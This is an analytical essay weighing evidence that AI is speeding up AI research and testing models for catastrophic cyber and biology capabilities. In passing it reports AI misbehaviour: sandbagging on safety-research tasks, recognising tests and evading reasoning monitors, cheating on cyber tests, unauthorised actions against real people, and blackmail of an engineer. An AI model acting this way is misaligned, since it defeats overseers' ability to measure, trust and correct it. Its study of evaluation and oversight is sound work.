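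A rough calculation with Anthropic's figures from the spring gives a similar answer. The company's index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, which is equivalent to about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about one point above the trend. Subtracting those five months from the 1.9 years of progress made that year leaves about 1.5 years.

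But if progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace, the estimated acceleration should have shrunk as newer models arrived. Instead, it rose from 1.7 to 1.9. That increase is well within the margin of error, so it is only weak evidence against Ord. Rodriguez reports two other replies. METR repeated its analysis with different benchmarks, models and statistical methods, and nearly every version showed progress about twice as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris adds that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, but the index was the only part of the analysis that Anthropic didn't redact.

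Naam had raised another objection in April, when Mythos first appeared. Zvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Naam put Anthropic's scores on Epoch's public scale and found that Mythos was above the company's own trend but not the industry's. Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead. Catching up is usually easier than leading because a follower knows what is possible and can copy some of the methods, so its progress may slow once it takes the lead.

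Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed whether the comparison was meaningful. Zvi thought it was, but still considered Mythos a break in the trend, because it should have the same weaknesses that lowered earlier Claude models' scores on the index. METR says Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models were. According to Rodriguez, Tadepalli checked the result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

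It is harder to tell whether progress on messy work has sped up, and METR says its estimate might not extend to such work. But an index of checkable tasks can also miss progress. METR points out that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have hardly accelerated, even though AI has begun solving famous open problems.

There is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's pace has increased, but weaker evidence that it has doubled. A range of 1.4 to 2 for checkable tasks seems reasonable without seeing the redacted data.

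### How much of the change comes from AI?

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. In Tadepalli's model, that speedup would require nearly three times as much research labour.

METR reached this figure partly by ruling out other causes. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. A hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez says these can't explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits an AI speedup, since the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code for hours on its own.

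In an interview, one researcher said the team had found promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." Most of the gain comes from AI assisting people in this way. Early in 2026, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish. By August it did about a quarter, still under supervision. As METR understands it, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers see signs that it soon might.

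None of this evidence separates AI's help very cleanly from other changes. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning in late 2025, that happened at almost the same time. In April, after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify behind Mythos to human research. METR accepts that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, so its 80% figure describes the situation a year later.

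More compute for experiments could also explain the acceleration, even if training compute is ruled out. Tadepalli credits research compute with much of Anthropic's acceleration. Companies can afford more experiments because their income is growing faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Better models bring in more money, which buys more compute, which helps produce better models. This loop could speed up progress even if AI did no research.

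A forecaster should allow for the chance that METR is mistaken. Suppose, for example, that AI had a 40% chance of making AI research at least 1.5 times as fast by late 2026 if scaling suffices, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Observing this speedup directly would have a likelihood ratio of 2. But suppose METR would report the speedup 90% of the time if it was real and 20% of the time if it wasn't. The chance of the report is then 48% if scaling suffices and 34% if it doesn't, so the ratio falls to 1.4. The hidden evidence matters so much because it could reduce the 20% chance of a false report.

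### What workers believe about their own speed

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is much easier, but their answers have a poor record of accuracy. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* explains that the programmers listed real tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. When they could, most chose the coding tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

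The programmers in METR's study expected AI to make them 24% faster. It made them 19% slower, yet afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but felt as if it had taken about 50. The programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. Nate Rush of METR said the study couldn't explain why. One participant, Quentin Anthony, suggested that it is more fun to keep pressing a button that might solve the whole problem than to do the work.

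The trial is weak evidence about what AI can do in late 2026, because the models have improved so much since. METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes problems with the method. Some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so the experiment tended to lose the people and tasks that AI helped most, and the true speed-up was probably larger than measured. The original trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

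Self-reported gains have nevertheless grown very quickly.

| When | Who or what | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Heavy users of AI at Anthropic | Median 2-fold, mean above 3-fold |
| Early 2026 | 349 technical workers | Median 1.4- to 2-fold in value of work |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic staff using Mythos | About 4-fold |
| April to June 2026 | Lines of code per Anthropic engineer | 8-fold |
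| Later in 2026 | Anthropic staff using Mythos 5 | About 6-fold |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff using the best internal model | About 12-fold |

The November figures come from a thread that wunan quoted on LessWrong, and the thread's author suspected that they were inflated. METR's *Featured Research* includes the survey of 349 workers, with a note that there are reasons to doubt the size of the gain. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

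In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explained what the fourfold claim would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if all its technical employees could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought the literal claim was very unlikely to be true. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

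The code figure is easier to verify but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate from the code figure how much research has sped up. In his model, if researchers spent half their time on other work and each project still needed as much of that work, even unlimited coding speed could only double useful code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers are writing code for more ideas that go nowhere, or that AI is also helping with the other work. Kwa says colleagues at METR disagree with the model's assumptions.

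METR calls the twelvefold figure very weak evidence. It comes from informal Slack polls that staff answered with little effort, and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. If the figure applied to all research labour, Tadepalli's model would predict progress about 3.9 times as fast, roughly twice what METR found. An error as large as the one in the 2025 trial would explain only part of the gap, since 12 divided by 1.4 is still more than 8.

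Bottlenecks could explain more of it. If staff were thinking only of the half of their work where AI helps most, a twelvefold gain there would make them about 1.8 times as productive overall. Some of the effect may also be delayed, because work staff did with a new model in October will mostly improve later models.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own research, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

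A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to disagree. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements can both be true. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, so a company may need more and more labour to keep its pace. If AI supplies that labour, progress can depend heavily on AI without getting any faster. A comparison with last year's pace would then show no acceleration, even if research would be much slower today without AI. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing a change since October, but a remark in an interview is weak evidence of one.

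DeepMind's steady trend is some evidence that part of Anthropic's acceleration has causes specific to Anthropic, such as catching up. If AI made research much faster wherever capable models were available, DeepMind should have noticed something by October. But the trend doesn't refute METR's result, because the companies use different indexes, DeepMind may rely less on AI in its research, and a 1.2x speed-up would be hard to see in a few noisy scores. An outside assessment of DeepMind with METR's level of access would be much stronger evidence.

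### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that applies when AI speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, whether the company observes this or expects it. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring what happens inside its own AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to Rodriguez. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration.

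The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's October estimate implied a roughly 40% chance that the true factor was already above 2. A threshold for something this hard to measure would work better if it specified a probability, for example by requiring action once there is a 25% chance that the pace of progress has doubled.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The statement shows that people with access to the hidden data expect AI's contribution to grow, but it isn't a new measurement. The company's incentives are mixed, since rapid progress attracts investors but failing to disclose a risk can get a company into legal trouble. Rodriguez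 notes that Anthropic had not said what it would do in response, only that it was evaluating the implications.

### Will the speed-up feed on itself?

Anthropic's expectation raises the question of whether faster research will produce AI that speeds up research further. The term "recursive self-improvement" is used too loosely to help answer it. The Indian Express uses it for AI that designs and develops its successor without human help, which nobody has reported. Amodei uses it for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which is already happening. Forecasters who ask whether recursive self-improvement "has started" may therefore get opposite answers from people who agree on the facts.

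A more useful question is whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Suppose doubling some measure of capability takes 12 months, and each doubling lets a company do 1.5 times as much research per month. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how much more research each further doubling needs.

| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
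|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | 9.6 months | 7.7 months | 6.1 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 times as much | 16 months | 21 months | 28 months |

The numbers are invented. AI makes research faster in every row, but progress accelerates only in the first, so a single measured speed-up can't settle the dispute. DeepMind's steady trend resembles the second row.

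Naam argues against self-accelerating progress partly from diminishing returns of this kind, and partly from the gap between agents' benchmark scores and the work they complete at OpenAI and Google. If agents usually fail at long real assignments, they can't take over the research. But METR found that most of Anthropic's gain came from assistance, which doesn't require agents to finish long assignments alone. Naam's evidence is therefore stronger against a fully automated loop than against a further speed-up with people in charge.

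METR looked for limits on data, algorithms, training compute and compute for experiments, and saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. Its view of these limits changed several times as it received more information, so it isn't confident. Diminishing returns may also set in gradually, without any single input running out.

The best test is whether the factor keeps rising. A forecaster could ask whether an assessor with access like METR's will find, by the end of 2027, that some company is improving its models at least three times as fast as before October 2025. For illustration, such a finding might have a 40% chance under sufficiency or indirect sufficiency and a 10% chance under insufficiency. A factor that stayed near 2 would suggest that AI's boost to research was lasting but not compounding. If companies slow down on purpose, the assessor would have to estimate how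 fast they could have improved their models.

A company could measure AI's contribution more directly by randomly assigning some research projects to teams that use only year-old models, while other teams use the newest ones. It could then compare how much each project improved a model for the same amount of compute. Researchers might accept an older model more readily than no AI at all, which would avoid some of the problems that spoiled METR's repeat of the programmer trial. The company would lose some progress on the restricted projects, but it would learn how much a year of better AI had sped up its research without relying on researchers' impressions of their own speed.

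## Testing for catastrophic capabilities directly

Developers and governments can test for dangerous abilities directly instead of inferring them from the pace of research. They give a model a task that resembles part of an attack and see whether it succeeds. These tests measure something closer to catastrophic capability than benchmarks or productivity figures do, but several steps still separate a successful test from mass harm.

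### From a threat to a test

Test designers begin with a threat scenario, such as a criminal with little technical skill using a model to take over a company's network. They work out which steps would stop that criminal today and build tasks that stand in for those steps, because a model that helps only with the easy ones adds little danger. They then try to bring out what the model can do, which is called elicitation, by improving prompts, providing tools, allowing more running time and removing safeguards that would make it refuse. Finally, they compare the model with people and check the result against a threshold, which they should have chosen in advance.

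| Stage | Example | What still separates it from harm |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A criminal takes over a company's network | Real attackers may want something else or use another route |
| Tasks | Gain control of a simulated network | A simulation has no real users and often no security staff |
| Elicitation | Safeguards off, large budget | A real attacker has to get around the safeguards |
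| Human comparison | The time an expert would need | Some criminals can already hire experts |
| Threshold | Success in an agreed share of attempts | Mass harm takes more than access to one network |

Most of these gaps make test results look more alarming than the real situation, but the first can make them look less alarming, because a model that fails at the route the designers imagined might succeed at one they overlooked. The human comparison matters because an ability is more dangerous when it changes what attackers can do. Sarma and colleagues recommend judging new capabilities by whether they shift the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, or weaken existing safeguards in biosecurity.

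The simplest cyber tests are puzzles in which the model breaks into one program to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's methods, criticises these puzzles as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring that real defenders do. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must exploit several weaknesses in sequence.

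### AISI's simulated networks

Models went from barely beating a weak network to reliably beating a hardened one in about eight months.

| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Soon afterwards | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Soon afterwards | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
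| December | Zero Energy, a hardened company | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The middle two counts come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The rise from 3 to 6 could easily be chance, but no earlier model had beaten Cooling Tower. Partial scores had given some warning before the first success. AISI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview averaged 22.

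AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the newest network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find their own. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

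AISI had also underestimated the trend. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded that projection too.

Zero Energy was easier than a real target in some ways. The safeguards were off, and although the network ran automated protection software, no person or AI was responding to the attack. AISI had also turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, according to Help Net Security. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise", although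 the models still had no login details. The next version will test one starting point outside the network and one inside.

The result is therefore strong evidence that these models can take over a hardened network from a foothold inside it when nobody is watching. It is weaker evidence that they can break in from outside, and almost no evidence about whether they could evade a competent security team. However, many real networks are much less secure than Zero Energy. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

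Success is less complete in tests on real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how a company that specialises in such tests set challenges to find unknown flaws in real products.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. That makes the failure on the elite challenges harder to interpret. The next generation of models might solve them, or they might require something that these models lack.

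Safeguards on OpenAI's service won't help if others release similar models for anyone to download and modify. AISI found that such open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra during 2027. But AISI's comparison covered progress only up to February 2026, and it cautioned that the gap might not predict how soon open models would match later jumps.

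### Helping people with biology

A biological attack requires physical work, so testers care about how much a model helps a person. In an uplift trial, some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the uplift is the difference between the groups' results.

In May 2025, Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan tasks related to biological weapons. The model made participants 2.5 times as successful, a result just below the company's threshold for stricter safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway.

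A ratio on its own is hard to interpret. An increase from 2% to 5% and one from 30% to 75% are both 2.5-fold, but the second would be far more worrying. A written plan is also much easier to produce than a laboratory result, because people in a laboratory lose time to contamination, faulty equipment and mistakes they don't notice. On the other hand, Opus 4 is now several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence of the most a late 2026 model could do.

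Later trials seem to have alarmed Anthropic. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Its filters are so strict that they also obstruct legitimate biologists, who complain about them, and competitors advertise their models as more permissive. A company would be unlikely to put up with this if its trials had found nothing. But Amodei doesn't give the trials' design or results, so a forecaster can't tell whether the models helped with planning or with practical work.

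Uplift trials also need many participants. Suppose 10% of participants would succeed without a model and 25% with one. A trial would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 in each group, the expected result is two successes without the model and five with it, a difference that could easily happen by chance. A small trial that finds no significant uplift is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

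### Where the developers' ratings stand

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, as it did GPT-6 Astra. It rates the new model "High", one level lower, for biology and chemistry. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that this is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement. AISI says its Zero Energy result supports the cyber rating.

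Anthropic's ratings look much lower. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers four kinds of threat. None is rated above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document for cybersecurity professionals. Two ratings had risen since the previous report. The rating for misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend, went from "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons rose after Anthropic discovered that a filter had had a gap for eleven months.

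OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, while Anthropic's describe the risk that remains after safeguards, so a model could be Critical on the first scale and low on the second. The filter gap raised Anthropic's rating without any change in the models' abilities. Someone asking whether the paradigm can reach catastrophic capability should therefore give much more weight to OpenAI's kind of rating and look for the test results behind Anthropic's. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research no longer help, though, because models have reached the ceiling on them.

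### Why a pass counts for more than a fail

Suppose weak elicitation makes a capable model fail a test 40% of the time, while luck or a flaw in the test lets an incapable model pass 2% of the time. A pass is 30 times as likely (60/2) if the model is capable as if it isn't, and a fail is about 0.4 times as likely (40/98). Starting from 50%, a pass raises the probability that the model is capable to 97%, while a fail lowers it only to 29%. For a fail to be as informative as this pass, capable models would have to fail only about 3% of the time.

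Running the test again may not help. If failures were independent, four in a row would lower the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to below 3%. But if the model failed because its tools were badly set up, it would fail every time, and a hundred failures would leave the probability at 29%, the same as after one. Testers learn more by changing the tools or the budget than by repeating the test.

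How much computation a model may use can determine a test's result. AISI found that letting agents use more computation changes how capable they appear, how hard a task they can solve, and how fast the best models seem to be improving. For its February estimate of the cyber trend, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text they read and write. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million, about 29 times as many. Under the February limit, AISI would probably have recorded 12 failures instead of 12 successes.

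Even a well-run test can miss a rare success. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. An attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, those attempts would cost less than $3,500. A real attacker might not get 20 attempts at one target, because the early ones could alert the defenders, but an attacker with many possible targets could try each one once.

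A model may also hold back, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the scored items described as safety research and 16% of those described as capabilities work, according to Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said there was no evidence of a strategy and that the model might have found the tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse. A model could easily find a test of dangerous abilities suspicious too.

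If holding back raised a capable model's failure rate from 40% to 70%, a pass would still have a likelihood ratio of 15. A fail would have a ratio of about 0.7, so it would lower a 50% probability only to 42%.

Developers do look for sandbagging. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check 1,000 randomly sampled records from its dangerous-capability tests. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* objects that this depends on the tested model revealing its intention in its visible reasoning. The objection is more serious now, because OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and, in some tests, is better at evading monitors of its reasoning.

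Safety precautions can also limit how much capability a test elicits. AISI found during a routine cyber test that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It ran Zero Energy without internet access, which protects outsiders but denies the model information that a real attacker would have.

A pass can also be misleading. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. If shortcuts let incapable models pass 20% of the time instead of 2%, the likelihood ratio of a pass would fall from 30 to 3. False passes are easier to correct than false fails, because reviewers can check the record of a pass to see whether the model used the ability in question. The record of a failed attempt rarely shows whether another approach would have worked.

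### When "it can't do that" stops being an answer

The argument from inability is that a model is safe because it can't cause the harm. It was the natural argument for early language models, and in November 2024 AISI published a template for applying it rigorously to cyberattacks. The developer identifies something that any route to the harm would require, then shows that the model can't do it even with strong elicitation. The test should be easier than the real attack, because a model that can't breach a weakly defended network, even with every advantage, is very unlikely to breach a well-defended one.

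The conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability has to hold for as long as the model is in use, including after other people have improved it. If the model lacks the capability because its developer removed dangerous material from the training data, that may not last. AISI tested this safeguard on open-weight protein models and found that it worked, but that it might not keep working after someone trained the model further.

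The argument also depends on a margin, which shrinks with each new model. If an attack requires tasks four times as long as a model can complete, and that length doubles every 4.7 months, new models will close the gap in about nine months. A developer that tests once a year could therefore go from a fourfold margin to none between two tests.

A developer that argues its model is safe because the model lacks dangerous capabilities has to show that it lacks them, so the argument fails once the developer can't rule them out, even if no one has proved the model is dangerous. While Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had no proof that Astra had reached that level, but it could no longer argue that the model lacked the capability, and it increased its testing of safeguards and security.

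The argument still applies to some extent to misalignment. In its August risk report, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Its later claims are about the models' goals and the company's safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its case that these capabilities could be stronger than it believes, or could change suddenly with scale.

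In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

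METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. METR's reason for agreeing that the risk was low becomes weaker with every gain in capability, so a reader who sees only the conclusion might be wrongly reassured about future models. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had put the risk from misaligned models at "very low".

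Once a developer can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause catastrophic harm, it has to show that the model won't try to or that safeguards would stop it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests specifically. Capability evidence is therefore unusually important when an inability argument is about to fail, because the arguments that must replace it are much less developed.

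### From one domain to general capability

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks cyberattack skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a company can train a model with dangerous hacking skills without intending to, and success in a cyber test is some evidence of broader ability. To take over Zero Energy, the models had to form hypotheses, run experiments and repair their own tools over many hours, and those skills are useful well beyond hacking.

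But models don't improve at the same speed in every domain. OpenAI rates the same model Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy at less than half the cost of GPT-6 Astra, yet its scores on some of OpenAI's biological tests fell slightly. Because cyberattacks are so easy to score, even sceptics about language models expect the models to do well at them.

Suppose a forecaster in early 2026 thought a success like the one on Zero Energy had a 50% chance of happening by the end of the year if scaling suffices, and a 35% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, which raises the starting odds that scaling suffices from 8:5 to about 11:5. The forecaster should change their estimate of the danger from cyberattack much more, because the test measures the ability to carry out cyberattacks almost directly. METR's time-horizon tasks also include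 cybersecurity, so anyone who has already updated on the time-horizon trend has counted part of this result.

Success in a very different domain would be more informative about the paradigm. For example, a forecaster might put the chance that OpenAI rates a model Critical in biology by the end of 2028 at 45% under sufficiency and 15% under insufficiency, for a ratio of 3. But OpenAI might assign the rating as a precaution because it can't rule the ability out. If there were a 30% chance of that whenever the model lacked the ability, the ratio would drop to about 1.5. A forecaster would do better to ask about a specific result, such as a large trial in which a model greatly improves novices' success at harmless laboratory work of comparable difficulty.

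## Combining the evidence and revising the probabilities

Much of the evidence about scaling overlaps. METR's time horizons, Anthropic's capability index and most estimates of AI-attributable acceleration depend on how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers, so a forecaster can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios. It is safer to make one large revision carefully, then ask what each remaining result adds.

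### One revision in full

In the running example, the new observation is that a leading company has been improving its models at nearly twice its earlier pace for about a year, mostly because of help from AI. This is harder to achieve than a 1.5-fold speed-up, so its likelihoods are lower. These numbers are illustrative, and for now the forecaster treats the observation as certain.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Likelihood | Product | New probability |
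|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 40% | 0.30 | 0.1200 | 54% |
| Indirect sufficiency | 25% | 0.30 | 0.0750 | 34% |
| Insufficiency | 25% | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 6% |
| Catch-all | 10% | 0.15 | 0.0150 | 7% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.2225 | 100%, before rounding |

The products add up to 0.2225, so the forecaster's starting views implied a 22% chance of this observation. Dividing each product by 0.2225 gives the new probabilities. The chance of general catastrophic capability by the end of 2036 rises from 77% to 92%.

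A likelihood of 0.30 under sufficiency is plausible because few people expected the acceleration so soon. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI already did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. Even then, the median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20.5% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 18%. Only the ratios between the four likelihoods affect the result, so dividing them all by ten would leave the new probabilities unchanged.

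A sceptic would object that 0.05 is too low, since AI could speed up work on language models even if the paradigm is insufficient. The sceptic might use 0.15 for insufficiency and 0.20 for the catch-all. The probabilities would then be 48% for sufficiency, 30% for indirect sufficiency, 15% for insufficiency and 8% for the catch-all. The chance of general catastrophic capability by the end of 2036 would be 85%.

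Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, goes further and argues that the acceleration is evidence only about the automation of AI research. Progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect, so someone who already expected AI to plateau before superintelligence has no reason to change their mind. Taken literally, his argument makes the likelihood 0.30 under insufficiency as well. The sceptic's probabilities would then be 41%, 26%, 26% and 7%, almost the same as at the start.

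That is right for one kind of sceptic but not for all. Suppose half of the insufficiency hypothesis consists of views on which language models barely help with research, and half of views on which they help a lot until they reach a ceiling. The acceleration has a 2% chance under the first half and a 28% chance under the second, which average to the sceptic's 0.15. After the revision, the views with a ceiling make up 93% of what remains of the insufficiency hypothesis, so a forecaster should mostly look for the ceiling rather than argue about whether AI can help researchers.

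All of these versions leave the odds of sufficiency to indirect sufficiency at 8 to 5, so the acceleration can't separate those two hypotheses.

### Counting one result several times

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes three alarmed specialists. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, expected an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Paul Christiano saw a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone or something would overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra wrote that some evidence, read naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year.

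All three of these statements came within weeks of METR's report on Anthropic, which Kokotajlo's group calls the biggest single source of its revision. Cotra works at METR, and she and Christiano are married. Someone who has already updated on the report should count the three statements only as evidence about how experts interpret it, and their combined likelihood ratio might be well below 2. Treating them as independent, with a ratio of 3 each, would instead move a reader from even odds to 27 to 1, or 96%.

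Several estimates can also rely on the same data. Six weeks before METR's report, the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 put Anthropic's speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Zvi. The later estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 came from the same index, so the three figures aren't independent.

Results that look different can also overlap. After the large revision, a forecaster already knows about the acceleration, so a short doubling time, such as METR's 3.6 months, is likely under every hypothesis. If its probability is 0.9 under all four, it should not change the forecast. Reusing the likelihoods of 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 from the earlier illustration would wrongly lower the probability of insufficiency from 6% to about 3.5%.

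It helps to group results that share a cause, such as test tasks, a company's data or an author. The forecaster can then update on the most informative result in each group and ask what each of the others adds.

### Incentives and withheld evidence

People outside Anthropic have only METR's report of the acceleration, and METR depends on the company for access. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic plans to give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, but that such arrangements are still at the companies' discretion and fall far short of the independence standards for bank examiners.

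Anthropic could redact anything in the report, but METR could still disclose how much access it had, that Anthropic had removed material, and whether a finding depended on that material. METR's staff had read the redacted material, so the redactions limit what others can check more than what METR could conclude. A few items that Anthropic never provided are more worrying, because METR might have reached a different conclusion if it had seen them.

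Anthropic wants to keep useful methods from its rivals whether the acceleration came from AI's help or from a better training recipe. The redactions are therefore about equally likely in both cases, and they are not proof that the company is hiding something alarming or that its evidence is weak. They mainly make the report less reliable.

The forecaster can include that reliability in the calculation. With the earlier illustrative rates of 90% for a true report and 20% for a false one, the chance of the report under sufficiency is

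0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.41

It is also 0.41 under indirect sufficiency, about 0.24 under insufficiency and about 0.31 under the catch-all. The new probabilities are 46%, 29%, 17% and 9%, instead of 54%, 34%, 6% and 7%. The chance of general catastrophic capability by the end of 2036 is 83% instead of 92%, so doubts about the source reduce the revision about as much as the sceptic's likelihoods did.

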